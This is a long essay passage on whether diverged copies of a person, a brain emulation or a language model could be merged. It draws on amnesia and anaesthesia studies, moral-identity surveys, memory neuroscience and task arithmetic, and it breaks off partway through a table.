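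Morris's neighbours deliberately call a lost day a bad one and are glad that it has gone, which Sava fails to do here. They can at least guess what they are refusing. The story shows that the original may also lose something when a merge is missed, and that someone other than the original or the copy may have made the choice. But only the Sava who wakes can complain about it, because the other died on the mission.

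### Two beliefs about the same merge

Brin's characters mostly agree that inloading is worth having, even when they withhold it from their dittos. In Orion's Arm, a collaborative online science fiction setting, people disagree about whether a merge preserves anyone. *Merging* describes two schools. Believers in Continuity Identity hold that a mind has to stay in its original brain or hardware, so a copy is a new individual from the start. Believers in Pattern Identity hold that original and copy are both authentic versions of one person. They typically expect both streams of consciousness to continue in the merged mind as long as it keeps the memories of both.

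Some Pattern believers still avoid merging. A merge turns two centres of consciousness into one, and they feel this to be a form of death. Their worry differs from the identity argument about Ana and her copy, because they already accept that both are the same person and object to the drop in number. This objection is awkward because it applies equally to Parfit's exam-taker when the halves of his mind reunite, and neither half seemed to have anything to fear. Anyone who holds that number matters would have to say that one half did have something to fear, or explain why ten minutes is too short to count.

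Even among the Continuity believers, a few join their minds to someone else's to learn what that person has seen, usually through a shared add-on that keeps the two minds separate. They want the memories for their own sake and don't think they are rescuing anyone. An original who thought this way might accept every merge a copy offered and would still believe that the copy had died.

The setting's less advanced merging machines mark each memory and trait with the mind it came from, so that the merged person can quickly tell them apart. Ana would not have to work out where each of her two Tuesdays took place. Time apart also need not do the damage it does in *Eclipse Phase*, since the setting's entry on forks makes an exception for copies that have stayed in close communication (Foust and Bowers, 2001). In another setting, Post-Self, people keep a long-lived copy close by merging it regularly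 and then copying again, according to the Post-Self wiki (2024). Conflicts arise there when both minds saw the same event from different sides, or have come to interpret things so differently that it affects how each remembers them. Ana and her copy would have such a conflict over the museum's message, which one of them read as a temptation to resist and the other as a piece of luck.

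## What a forgotten day takes away, and what it leaves

People sometimes lose hours of memory during medical treatment or heavy drinking, and psychologists have tested what those hours leave behind. This evidence matters to the claim that erasing a copy is no worse than forgetting a day, because that comparison depends on what forgetting does to people.

### Awake without storing the day

Doctors give the sedative midazolam before unpleasant procedures, partly so that patients will not remember them. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* explains that the drug makes neurons less excitable and limits what a patient can later recall of events after the injection. The patient may chat with a nurse and follow instructions but remember none of it by evening, though memories from before the injection remain.

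Heavy drinking can have the same effect. According to *When The Record Skips* (2025), an article in the Amsterdam student magazine *Spiegeloog*, people with a blood alcohol level of 0.16 per cent or more can remember what they said a minute ago but may not remember it the next day. Alcohol inhibits the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps turn recent experience into lasting memory. Transient global amnesia causes a similar gap without any drug. For some hours a person cannot retain anything new and may ask the same question every few minutes, though they still know who they are. The attack usually ends within a day, but the memory of those hours does not come back.

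In all these cases the brain fails to store the day, but Ana's copy stores its day normally. At 17:59 it can remember all ten hours. A patient who had spent those hours under midazolam would have lost the morning long before and would have little left to lose by evening. The copy loses the whole day at once. Parfit's sleeping pill is a closer match because it erased memories already formed, but it removed only half an hour.

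### Traces of hours that nobody remembers

People with amnesia often keep something from an experience they can't recall. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* retells a famous anecdote in which the Swiss neuropsychiatrist Claparède shook hands with an amnesic patient and pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand. The next day she refused to shake his hand, although she couldn't recall why. This is conditioning, in which a bad experience makes someone wary of whatever came with it.

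Moods can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* describes an experiment by Justin Feinstein and colleagues with five amnesic patients. The patients watched sad film clips on one day, including a funeral, and funny ones on another, and rated their feelings before, right after and 20 to 30 minutes after the clips. Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, they remembered few details, if any, but their mood still persisted at the last rating. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* reports that all five had severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, so undetected memories of the films are unlikely to explain the lasting moods. The experiment was small, however, and tracked moods for only about half an hour, much less than a night.

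People given midazolam can also keep learning some things while failing to store others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and people can pick up more complicated patterns of this kind without noticing that they are reasoning. *The Neuropharmacology of Implicit Learning* describes a placebo-controlled study by Frank and colleagues in which people given midazolam were worse at recalling names but better at these unnoticed inferences. They were still learning, though researchers disagree about the hippocampus's role. Frank and colleagues suggested that the drug had switched off the hippocampus and let a competing learning system take over. Greene, in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, objected that a drug injected into a vein reaches the whole brain, and that two imaging studies had looked for an effect on blood flow in the hippocampus and found none. In their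 reply, *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, Frank and colleagues maintained that midazolam impairs explicit memory, which people can consciously recall, far more than implicit memory, which shows only in what they do.

The evidence is weaker for priming, in which seeing a word makes it easier to recognise or complete later, even for someone who doesn't remember seeing it. Amnesic alcoholics often seem to show normal priming, but *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions* presents an argument that this may be largely because the healthy people they are compared with have misleadingly low scores.

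Sometimes there may be no trace. *Alterations in whole-brain dynamic functional stability during memory tasks under dexmedetomidine sedation* reports tests on 16 people, first awake and then under another sedative. Awake, they had a median score of 40 for explicit memory and 6.7 for implicit memory. Under sedation, neither score differed significantly from zero. The implicit effect was small even when they were awake, so a test on 16 people could easily miss a weaker one, but these results are no evidence that a trace remained.

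### Would the traces reassure anyone?

These findings make the objection to Hanson's forgotten party more specific. The objection is that the guest wakes up with the brain that was at the party, while an erased spur leaves the original unchanged. Suppose Ana had taken midazolam and read the letters herself. On Wednesday she might find the handwriting slightly easier to read without knowing why. If her copy reads the letters instead and is then erased, Ana reads the handwriting no better than she did on Monday.

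The reply that such traces are too slight to matter still looks strong. Nobody waiting for a sedative takes comfort in the thought that they might keep a little skill or a vague dislike of the surgeon, and most patients have never heard of priming. If traces were what reassured people, they would dread a sedative that left none, but it is hard to believe that many would be frightened to learn that dexmedetomidine is such a drug.

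But having the same brain the next day might reassure people, whether or not it keeps any traces. A survey could separate the two explanations by describing four ways of losing a day and asking people how much they would dread each one.

| | Some mood or skill reaches the next day | Nothing reaches the next day |
|---|---|---|
| The same brain carries on | An ordinary blackout | A drug returns the brain exactly to its state that morning |
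| Another brain carries on | Ana gets the copy's new skill and mood, but no memories | Erasure |

People should be calmer about the two cases on the left if the traces reassure them, and about the two in the top row if the survival of the brain does. Hanson's comparison would be best supported if people felt much the same about all four. The drug that resets the brain is the most useful test, because it leaves no more trace than erasure does but gives nobody a reason to say that one brain has replaced another.

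People should also answer from the copy's position in the afternoon, because someone looking ahead from 7:59 can expect to be the one at the sister's house. Even then, the answers would show only what people find reassuring. Parfit could reply that those who care about having the same brain are mistaken.

### Pain that nobody remembers

Besides losing its memories, the copy may have had a terrible day. In real surgeries, some patients seem to feel pain and then forget it.

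Patients under general anaesthesia often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so someone who became aware could not show it. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* describes a way round this, the isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s. An anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one forearm before giving the paralysing drug, so the drug does not reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze again if in pain.

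*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports on 260 anaesthetised adults at six sites, tested just after doctors inserted a breathing tube. Twelve responded to commands, and five of those signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery recalled anything from the operation. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. Eleven per cent responded, and about half of those indicated pain. One patient clearly recalled the surgery, but none remembered the commands. Response rates vary widely with the drugs used and the moment of testing. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients, about 35 per cent, responded at some point.

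A squeeze does not prove that a patient is suffering. Patients in these studies do not spontaneously move their free hand to raise the alarm, as we would expect if they were fully awake and in agony. But Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that memory, responsiveness and experience do not always occur together under anaesthesia, and concludes that a patient's failure to recall anything does not establish that there was no experience. People can also forget pain that began while they were awake. Injections of the anaesthetic propofol often hurt, and many patients visibly react, but *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* reports that only 102 of 1,043 patients remembered the pain the next day.

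Parfit's case My Past or Future Operations bears on whether suffering matters if nobody remembers it. He imagines being in hospital for an operation that is safe but very painful, during which he must stay awake to help the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug makes patients forget the last few hours. He wakes up and asks a nurse whether he has had his operation. She knows the facts about two patients but cannot remember which one he is, so either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today.

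Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten hours of pain, and he expects most people to feel the same. People are biased towards the future, and they mind pain much less once it is over. Forgetting does not explain the relief. In a second version of the case, he remembers yesterday's pain but not how long it lasted, and he would still rather have had five hours of it with none to come than two hours with another hour ahead.

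The patient who still has an hour of painful surgery ahead also knows that he will forget it, but he has reason to dread it. Parfit considers an opposing view that someone could ignore future pain if they would have no memories while suffering and no memory of the pain later, a condition he calls "a double dose of amnesia". He finds this view controversial and points out that it does not apply to his patient, who will have all his memories during the operation. He adds that someone who knows they are about to die would still be concerned to learn that the death will be painful, though they will never remember the pain.

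This last example fits the copy closely. At 14:00, a copy with a migraine has all Ana's memories up to that morning and can expect four more hours of pain. It has a reason to want a painkiller whether it will die, forget or sleep at 18:00. *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* similarly argues that the prospect of amnesia gives real patients no reason to fear a painful procedure less. Medical practice does not always follow this. As *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* notes, sedation that leaves a patient conscious often prevents memories more fully than it relieves pain. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, compares Parfit's case with patients who become aware during surgery and receive a drug to make them forget. He asks whether such patients are owed compensation, which an erased copy could not receive.

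On Wednesday Ana is a poor judge of how bad the copy's Tuesday was. Like the patient whose operation is over, she has no pain ahead of her and remembers none, so she may willingly send out another copy. Claparède's patient had learned not to offer her hand, but if a computer erases each copy, Ana could repeat the same painful day for years without growing warier, unless someone sends her a report.

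A merge would warn Ana, but it could not undo the pain, because the copy has already felt it. It might add to the suffering if remembering the migraine is unpleasant. Parfit points out that some memories of pain are painful and others are not. The originals in Brin's novel who refuse the memories of a bad day avoid only the unpleasantness of remembering it. A merge that left out the worst hours would spare Ana that unpleasantness while returning most of the copy's memories, and the copy might well agree to it.

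But some people would rather have a bad memory than a gap. *Awake intubation creates feelings of being in a vulnerable situation* reports interviews with patients who were awake while doctors put in a breathing tube. One older man remembered nothing between going to hospital and coming home, and he said this was the worst part of the procedure. Other patients were content to forget. After a copy has a bad day, the original could reasonably choose either to merge or not to, but neither choice would make the day any better for the copy.

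### Character and memory

The arguments for merging assume that memories of the day are an important part of what the copy stands to lose. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested which parts of the mind people think make someone who they are. In all five of their online experiments, American participants considered moral traits the most important.

| Situation | Participants | Measure | Moral traits | Memory |
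|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim loses one mental ability after a partial brain transplant | 148 | Disagreement that he is still Jim, 1–7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | How much the person changes, 0–100% | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| Jim's soul enters a new body | 318 | Agreement that the trait goes with it, 1–7 | 4.73 | 4.21 |
| Someone is reincarnated | 118 | How often people pick the trait as the one that survives | 59–89%, by trait | Not tested |
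| A friend has changed after 40 years | 79 | How much the change alters his true self, 0–100% | 54–74, by trait | 22–49, by item |

In the transplant experiment, Jim's average rating was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, so losing his memories did make people less sure that he was still Jim. But only the loss of his moral conscience took the average past 4, the neutral point. In the reincarnation experiment, people could choose moral traits or others, such as humour and intelligence, and they chose every moral trait more often than any of the others. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and lists it as successful.

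The pill experiment is the most useful for Ana's copy because it distinguishes between kinds of memory. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7 per cent, near the bottom of the 62 items. Losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53.4 per cent, and losing traumatic memories scored 65.5 per cent. These results support Hanson's view about dull errands, though the participants were rating years of commuting, not one day of it. They give his view less support if the copy spends its day at a parent's bedside.

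To study real patients rather than imaginary pills and souls, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with a disease that damages the nervous system. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people callous or dishonest. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Respondents reported how much the patient's symptoms and traits had changed, and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

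Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed as people, and those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis the least, though the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each symptom predicted perceived identity change when the other symptoms were held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73-standard-deviation increase in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for amnesia.

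Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for amnesia was 0.28, which was not statistically significant. But 114 patients may be too few to detect a moderate effect, so it is safer to conclude that moral change matters much more to relatives than memory loss does.

Ana shares the copy's honesty and kindness and will still have both on Wednesday, so by the standard these relatives used, very little is missing. But every patient in the survey was one person whom a relative compared with an earlier self, while Ana and the copy are alive at the same time. At noon on Tuesday they already have the same moral character, and that does not make the woman washing lettuce the same person as the one at the desk. If sharing a character doesn't make them one person at noon, it is hard to see how it could make Ana's survival count as the copy's at 18:00.

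The relatives were also judging someone else's identity, and Strohminger and Nichols leave open whether people give morality the same weight when they judge their own. Ana's sister would be right to judge her unchanged on Wednesday, but the copy at 17:59 wants to know whether it will wake up, which a survey of relatives can't answer. The findings do suggest that other people will barely notice an erasure, so they may be slow to object to one.

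They also suggest that returning ten hours of routine memories would restore something people rate as fairly minor, while blending two characters could alter what they rate as most important. If the merged mind lost half of Ana's new forgiveness towards her sister, the sister might notice that more than any number of forgotten letters. But a merge that left Ana's character unchanged would lose something important to some copies. Suppose the copy realises, while reading, that Ana once took credit for a colleague's discovery, and resolves to admit it. If the merge returns the memory without the resolve, Ana will remember deciding to admit it but may still say nothing.

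## Whether diverged brain emulations could be merged

Technicians could return the copy's resolve along with its memories only if they knew a good deal about how brains store both. Copying an em doesn't require this knowledge. An em consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, including the strength of each connection between its neurons. A computer can copy the list even if nobody knows what any of the numbers do.

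Merging is more like combining two edited versions of that page. By 18:00, Ana and her copy differ in a great many numbers. Some of the differences store memories of the letters or the visit, others reflect tiredness or hunger, and many of the changed connections also help store much older memories. Merging would require the kind of understanding that Hanson's scenario rules out.

Ana and her copy would be easier to merge than two strangers. They were the same at 8:00, so nearly every neuron in the copy has a counterpart in Ana with nearly the same connections, and technicians would know which numbers to compare.

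### How a brain stores a day

*From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018) summarises a workshop at which the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth said that long-term memories are stored in the patterns and strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. A synapse tends to strengthen when the neurons it connects are active together.

The hippocampus changes quickly, and a single experience involves many of its cells. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, report that when a rodent explores a new place, the experience activates 2–6 per cent of cells in the dentate gyrus, 20–40 per cent in CA3 and 40–70 per cent in CA1, all parts of the hippocampus. If two memories each used a random 4 per cent of the dentate gyrus, only one in 25 of the first memory's cells would also belong to the second. If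 each used a random half of CA1, they would share half their cells there, so no group of CA1 cells could store the memory of one afternoon alone.

Other regions also support memory, and over time memories come to depend more on the cortex, a process called consolidation. *Sleep Modulates the Neural Substrates of Both Spatial and Contextual Memory Consolidation* reports that after people learned their way around a virtual town and slept, their navigation depended less on the hippocampus and more on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits. They navigated about as well as before, so nobody could have detected the shift from their behaviour.

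This is a reason to merge early. On Tuesday evening, much of what the copy needs to pass on is probably still in recent changes to its hippocampus. A month later, technicians would have to look for Tuesday's changes across the cortex, among those from thirty other days.

### Adding the two days' changes

Let W0 stand for all the connection strengths at 8:00, dA for the changes in Ana by 18:00, and dB for the changes in the copy. The simplest merge is:

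W = W0 + dA + dB

If a connection had strength 0.50 at 8:00, rose to 0.60 in Ana and fell to 0.45 in the copy, its merged strength is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.55. Averaging the two brains would give 0.525, which keeps only half of each brain's change.

A linear associative memory, a simple mathematical model of recall, shows when addition works. Some of its cells represent a cue, such as the sight of a kitchen, and others represent what the cue brings to mind. Suppose there are four cue cells. The sister's kitchen activates cells 1 and 2, and during the visit the connection from each of them to "apology" rises from 0 to ½. The handwriting activates cells 3 and 4, and in the copy their connections to "writer's name" rise to ½. To recall something, the model adds up the connections from the active cue cells. After the merge, the kitchen brings back the apology at strength ½ + ½ = 1 and the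 name at strength 0. The two memories don't interfere because their cue patterns share no cells, which makes the patterns orthogonal.

Suppose the handwriting activates cells 2 and 3 instead, perhaps because cell 2 responds to the smell of coffee and there was coffee in both rooms. The cues then share half their cells, an overlap of 0.5.

| Cue cell | Active for the kitchen | Active for the handwriting | Connection to "apology" | Connection to "writer's name" |
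|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The kitchen still brings back the apology at strength 1, but half of the writer's name now comes with it. In general, let p and q be the two cue patterns, scaled to length 1, and a and b the things they should bring to mind. Learning adds dA = a pᵀ in one brain and dB = b qᵀ in the other. If W0 has no response to either cue, the merged brain responds to p with:

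W p = a (p·p) + b (q·p) = a + (p·q) b

The unwanted part is the other memory multiplied by the overlap.

The model would give the same result without merging, because one person who made the visit and then read the letters would end up with exactly the same connections. But a real person might notice that the handwriting kept reminding her of her sister, and learn to separate the two memories. For instance, if the connections from cells 1, 2 and 3 to "apology" became ⅔, ⅓ and −⅓, the kitchen would still trigger full recall of the apology and the handwriting would trigger none. Ana and the copy could not make this correction before the merge, because each had only one of the memories. Technicians could make it if they knew which cues belonged to which memories, but dA is the sum of everything Ana learned that day and does not separate one memory from another. The merged mind might have to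 learn the correction itself over the next few days.

Small overlaps between cues also add up. With random cue patterns spread over N cells, the unwanted recall from M other memories is typically about √(M/N) times as strong as the memory itself. For 10,000 cells and 100 memories, this ratio is 0.1, which is tolerable. If a thousand copies each added 100 memories in one night, the ratio would be about 3.2, and the noise would drown out every memory. Real brains have far more cells, but a thousand copies reading similar letters would also have cues that overlap far more than random ones.

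### What the sum leaves out

Real neurons do not simply add up their inputs. In many models, a neuron fires only when its input crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a certain face gives a neuron an input of 0.7 at 8:00. Ana's day and the copy's day each add 0.2, so the input reaches 0.9 in both and the neuron fires in neither. The merged mind has both additions, so the input reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires.

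Brains also grow and lose synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues count both among the minimum requirements for an emulation. If Ana and the copy each lose the same connection of strength 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.3, and a connection that used to excite the next cell now inhibits it. The formula would also double the strength of their memory of the museum's message, because both of them read it. Technicians could count matching changes only once, but the same synapse may have strengthened in Ana because of the kitchen and in the copy because of the letters.

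Homeostatic adjustment, which keeps neurons from becoming too active or too quiet, can also cause errors in a merge. Suppose the connections into a cell add up to 100 units at 8:00. A day's learning adds 10 units, and the cell then scales all its connections down proportionally to bring the total back to 100. The old connections now make up about 91 units and the new ones about 9. If the merge adds the changes from two such days, the old connections keep about 82 units, close to the 83 they would keep in someone who lived the days one after the other. With Ana and ten copies, however, the formula subtracts about 9 units from the old connections eleven times, which leaves nothing. In someone who lived eleven such days in a row, they would still have about 35. Technicians could avoid this by undoing the scaling in each brain and applying it once at the end, if they knew the cell's scaling rule.

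The merged mind would have two memories of the same hour. According to *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, hippocampal cells that respond to an animal's location often also carry information about time, objects and whether an experience was good or bad. Asking the merged mind what it was doing at 15:00 would therefore cue both memories. It might recall them as a single muddled scene, or as one event after the other. No brain has ever had to store two separate experiences of the same hour, so there is no evidence on which is more likely.

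### Replaying the copy's day to Ana

Instead of editing synapses, technicians could make Ana's brain go through the copy's day and form the memories itself. Sleep is a natural time to try. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes rodent recordings in which hippocampal cells that fired together while the animal explored a maze tended to fire together again during sleep, in the same order. Rasch and colleagues had volunteers learn a grid of images in a scented room. Those who smelled the scent again during deep sleep remembered the images better.

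But the scent strengthened something the sleepers had already learned, and Ana has never seen the letters. Wiley describes an experiment that is a little closer to her case, presented by Dong Song of the University of Southern California. Researchers recorded firing patterns in rats' brains during a lever-pressing task. After the rats had forgotten the task, the researchers stimulated their neurons in the recorded pattern, and the rats behaved as if they remembered it. Each rat got back a pattern that suited its own brain. The copy's patterns would suit Ana's brain nearly as well, since the two brains matched at 8:00.

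To give Ana the copy's thoughts, technicians would have to record its neurons firing and impose the pattern on hers, in several regions at once. If they only showed her what the copy saw, she would read the letters with her own thoughts and might miss the turn of phrase that the copy noticed. *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* found that when rats sleep, the hippocampus replays places and the ventral striatum replays rewards slightly later. A replay confined to the hippocampus might therefore let Ana remember the letters without the copy's fondness for their writer. The study also noted that nobody had yet proved that replay causes consolidation.

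Replay is relearning, so it takes time. Replaying ten hours of experience at normal speed would take longer than a night's sleep. Natural replay happens during bursts called ripples, which last 40–120 milliseconds according to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*. If a 100-millisecond ripple could carry one second of experience, ten hours would need 36,000 ripples, which would take an hour without pauses. If Ana is an em, running her faster would shorten the wait for everyone else, but her brain would still have to do the same amount of learning.

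The timing of the replay could also link unrelated memories. *The future of integrative neuroscience* describes mice that received a shock after a signal. The cells that stored this memory stayed excitable for several hours. When the mice encountered something harmless during that time, the new memory used some of the same cells and became linked to the shock. If Ana's brain replays the letters a few hours after the visit, she may come to associate them with her sister without knowing why.

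With replay, Ana would remember reading the letters as her own experience, because her own brain would have gone through it. But if the copy had a migraine, Ana might have to suffer it again on Tuesday night. Adding the changes instead would give her the memory of the pain without making her go through it.

### Joining the two minds by a link

Sotala and Valpola propose connecting the two brains until anything one can consciously recall is available to the other. The corpus callosum, which joins the brain's hemispheres, has 200–250 million fibres, and they think a link between two people would probably need at least millions. A 2006 implant that let a paralysed patient control a robotic hand had only 96 electrodes. Two emulations on the same computer would not need a physical link, since connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other may be no different from connecting two neurons in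 the same brain.

The brains would still have to learn to use the connections. In the theory that Sotala and Valpola rely on, each area of the cortex chooses between rival interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas influence the choice. This keeps the whole cortex attending to the same thing. But an area has to learn from experience what another area's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a brain and an artificial extension of it. Ana and her copy could well be quicker, because the same cells meant almost the same things in both of them that morning.

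A link gives access to memories without moving them. If someone cuts it, neither mind can reach the other's memories, so if the technicians linked the copy to Ana at 18:00 and switched off its brain at midnight, Ana would lose access to the copy's memories. If Ana made a copy every day for a year and no memories moved between the brains, she would end the year as 366 linked brains. Sotala and Valpola point out that memories do move between regions within one brain, and hope that they could also move gradually into an artificial extension.

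Their preferred design uses such extensions to let several streams of thought share one set of synapses. They write that one need only "combine the synaptic changes" from each stream, but this is the problem of dA and dB again, and they do not say how to solve it. Sharing synapses from 8:00 onwards would help, however, because each change would build on the last and the two sets of memories would never diverge. Ana might then find that she knew who wrote the letters while she was still washing lettuce.

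| Route | What technicians must know | Time needed | Would Ana remember it from the inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the changes | All the connections at 8:00 and in both brains at 18:00, and the rules by which brains adjust them | Perhaps minutes | Yes, if the two days do not interfere too much |
| Replay | How the copy's neurons fired in many regions, and how to make Ana's do the same | Hours, perhaps many nights | Yes, but she goes through the experience herself |
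| Link | Which neurons to connect; the brains learn the rest | Days to years | Yes, for as long as the link or the moved memories last |

If Ana has a biological brain, the first route is currently impossible. Mapping every synapse in a brain requires slicing it up after death, and no instrument can reset billions of synapses in a living one.

### Memories that researchers have made in mice

Ramirez and colleagues review experiments in which they altered mice so that neurons active during a chosen period became sensitive to light. A drug in the animals' food prevented this labelling at other times. In the first experiment, the researchers labelled the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice received shocks in one box. When they later shone light on those cells in a different, harmless box, the mice froze in fear, but mice whose labelled cells had been active in a harmless place did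 not.

The researchers then created a false memory. They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored box A, where nothing bad happened. The next day they used light to reactivate those cells while giving the mice shocks in box B. When the mice returned to box A, they froze, though they had never been shocked there. They showed little fear in a third box. Recalling the false memory and recalling the real one each activated about 25 per cent of cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

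The two memories interfered with each other, much as overlapping cues do in the simple model. Mice with the false memory were less afraid of box B than mice that had received only ordinary training there. When light reactivated the false memory while they were in box B, the two fears added together. In mice for which box A had stayed harmless, reactivating the cells that had encoded box A made them less afraid while in box B. The false-memory method also failed in CA1, where 40–70 per cent of the cells had become sensitive to light. Ramirez and colleagues had predicted this, since activating half the cells in a region may not represent any one place.

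Such a link can involve an old memory. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that researchers labelled cells in 17-day-old mice and reactivated them 46 days later during a shock. The mice became afraid of a place they had known only as infants. The cells still represented that place after more than six weeks of development, which is mildly encouraging for matching a copy's cells with the original's after some time apart. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex controls past experience-dependent memory updating* describes the same kind of false link made by stimulating cells outside the hippocampus, in the cortex.

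All these experiments joined a real memory to a real shock, but Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) used neither in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*. They stimulated the part of a mouse's brain that responds to one particular smell, together with pathways that signal either reward or something unpleasant. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, though they had never smelled it before. Like natural memories, the artificial ones depended on the amygdala. According to Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*, the researchers had first worked out which circuits form the natural memory, and then stimulated those circuits in other animals. This is the nearest anyone has come to moving a memory between brains, but it moved only a single association, and the researchers knew in advance where a mouse's brain handles that smell, whereas nobody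 knows where Ana's brain would store an unfamiliar handwriting.

Freezing and sniffing also can't show whether a mouse consciously remembers anything. Ramirez and colleagues leave open whether the false memory they created was more than a conditioned fear. People, however, can say what they experience. In an old result mentioned in the review, 8 per cent of patients with epilepsy reported vividly recalling some episode when the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated their temporal lobes. So artificial stimulation can produce something that feels like remembering, at least when the memory may already be there.

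### How far brain emulation has come

No existing emulation could test any of these routes, because none can yet learn from a day's experience. Two copies of Eon's fly run for a simulated day might end up in different places with different neurons firing, but without plasticity their connections would be unchanged, so dA and dB would both be zero. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the fly also relies on hand-chosen links from a few of its neurons to a body trained separately to walk.

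Maps of brains have improved faster than models of them. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. According to Nexithon Technologies, it contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections, though researchers have checked the neurons at both ends of only 40.1 per cent of the connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report a map of about one cubic millimetre of human brain, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

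A wiring map may not be enough either. Scientists have long known the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and still cannot emulate it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. If he is right, the W in the formula has to include much more than connection strengths. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

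*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation in China of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, run on 14,000 graphics chips. Its wiring was a guess based on a scan of one researcher's brain, and it ran at 1/120 of normal speed for five minutes of simulated time. At that speed, the copy's ten hours with the letters would take fifty days. Schons thinks the first convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, so they would not have any particular person's memories. Stanford's digital twin has a similar limitation, since its makers plan to train it on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter. Emulating Ana in particular would require a further advance after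 the first emulation of a generic human brain.

Nobody can yet read a memory from a static map of synapses, which would be the most direct way to check a merge. Carboncopies (2025), a foundation that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first team to do this with a non-trivial memory. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025, and experts at the prize event could not agree on what should count as non-trivial. Until someone can do this, the only way to test a merge is to run the merged mind and ask it what it remembers.

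Many early merges would probably fail that test. Sotala and Valpola say no one knows what kind of process would leave a merged mind sane, and cite Carl Shulman's suggestion that researchers could find out by trial and error on ems, deleting the failures. The ems most likely to agree to this would be those who think of deletion as a brief amnesia, but they would also have the least use for a merge. An em who believes that only a merge makes a copy's ending like sleep would have to let many of its copies die, by its own standards, before a merge succeeded.

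## Whether diverged AI model states can be merged

People can already test merges by trial and error on language models, which companies routinely copy, run and end. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In each session the model also has a context, which consists of the text it is working from and the intermediate results the computer stores as the model reads and writes. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies usually share the same weights, which stay fixed while they work, so they differ only in their contexts.

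Suppose a historian gives the box of unsigned letters to a language model, which starts one copy to read the letters and another to search an archive's catalogue. Neither copy's weights change during this work, so the formula for adding two brains' changes has no changes to combine. The computer could still join the two contexts, or each copy could write a report for the model that started it. Merging weights becomes an option only if somebody trains each copy on its work.

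### Adding the changes in weights

The basic method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. They took a model with weights θ₀, trained copies of it on different tasks, and subtracted θ₀ from each copy's final weights. The difference, τ, lists how far every weight moved. For two copies, the merged model is:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

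The researchers chose λ by testing merged models on examples they had held back from training. If λ is 1, the merge adds both changes in full, as in the formula for brains. If λ is ½, it averages the two copies. Three weights might change like this:

| Weight | Start | Change in first copy | Change in second copy | Added (λ = 1) | Averaged (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
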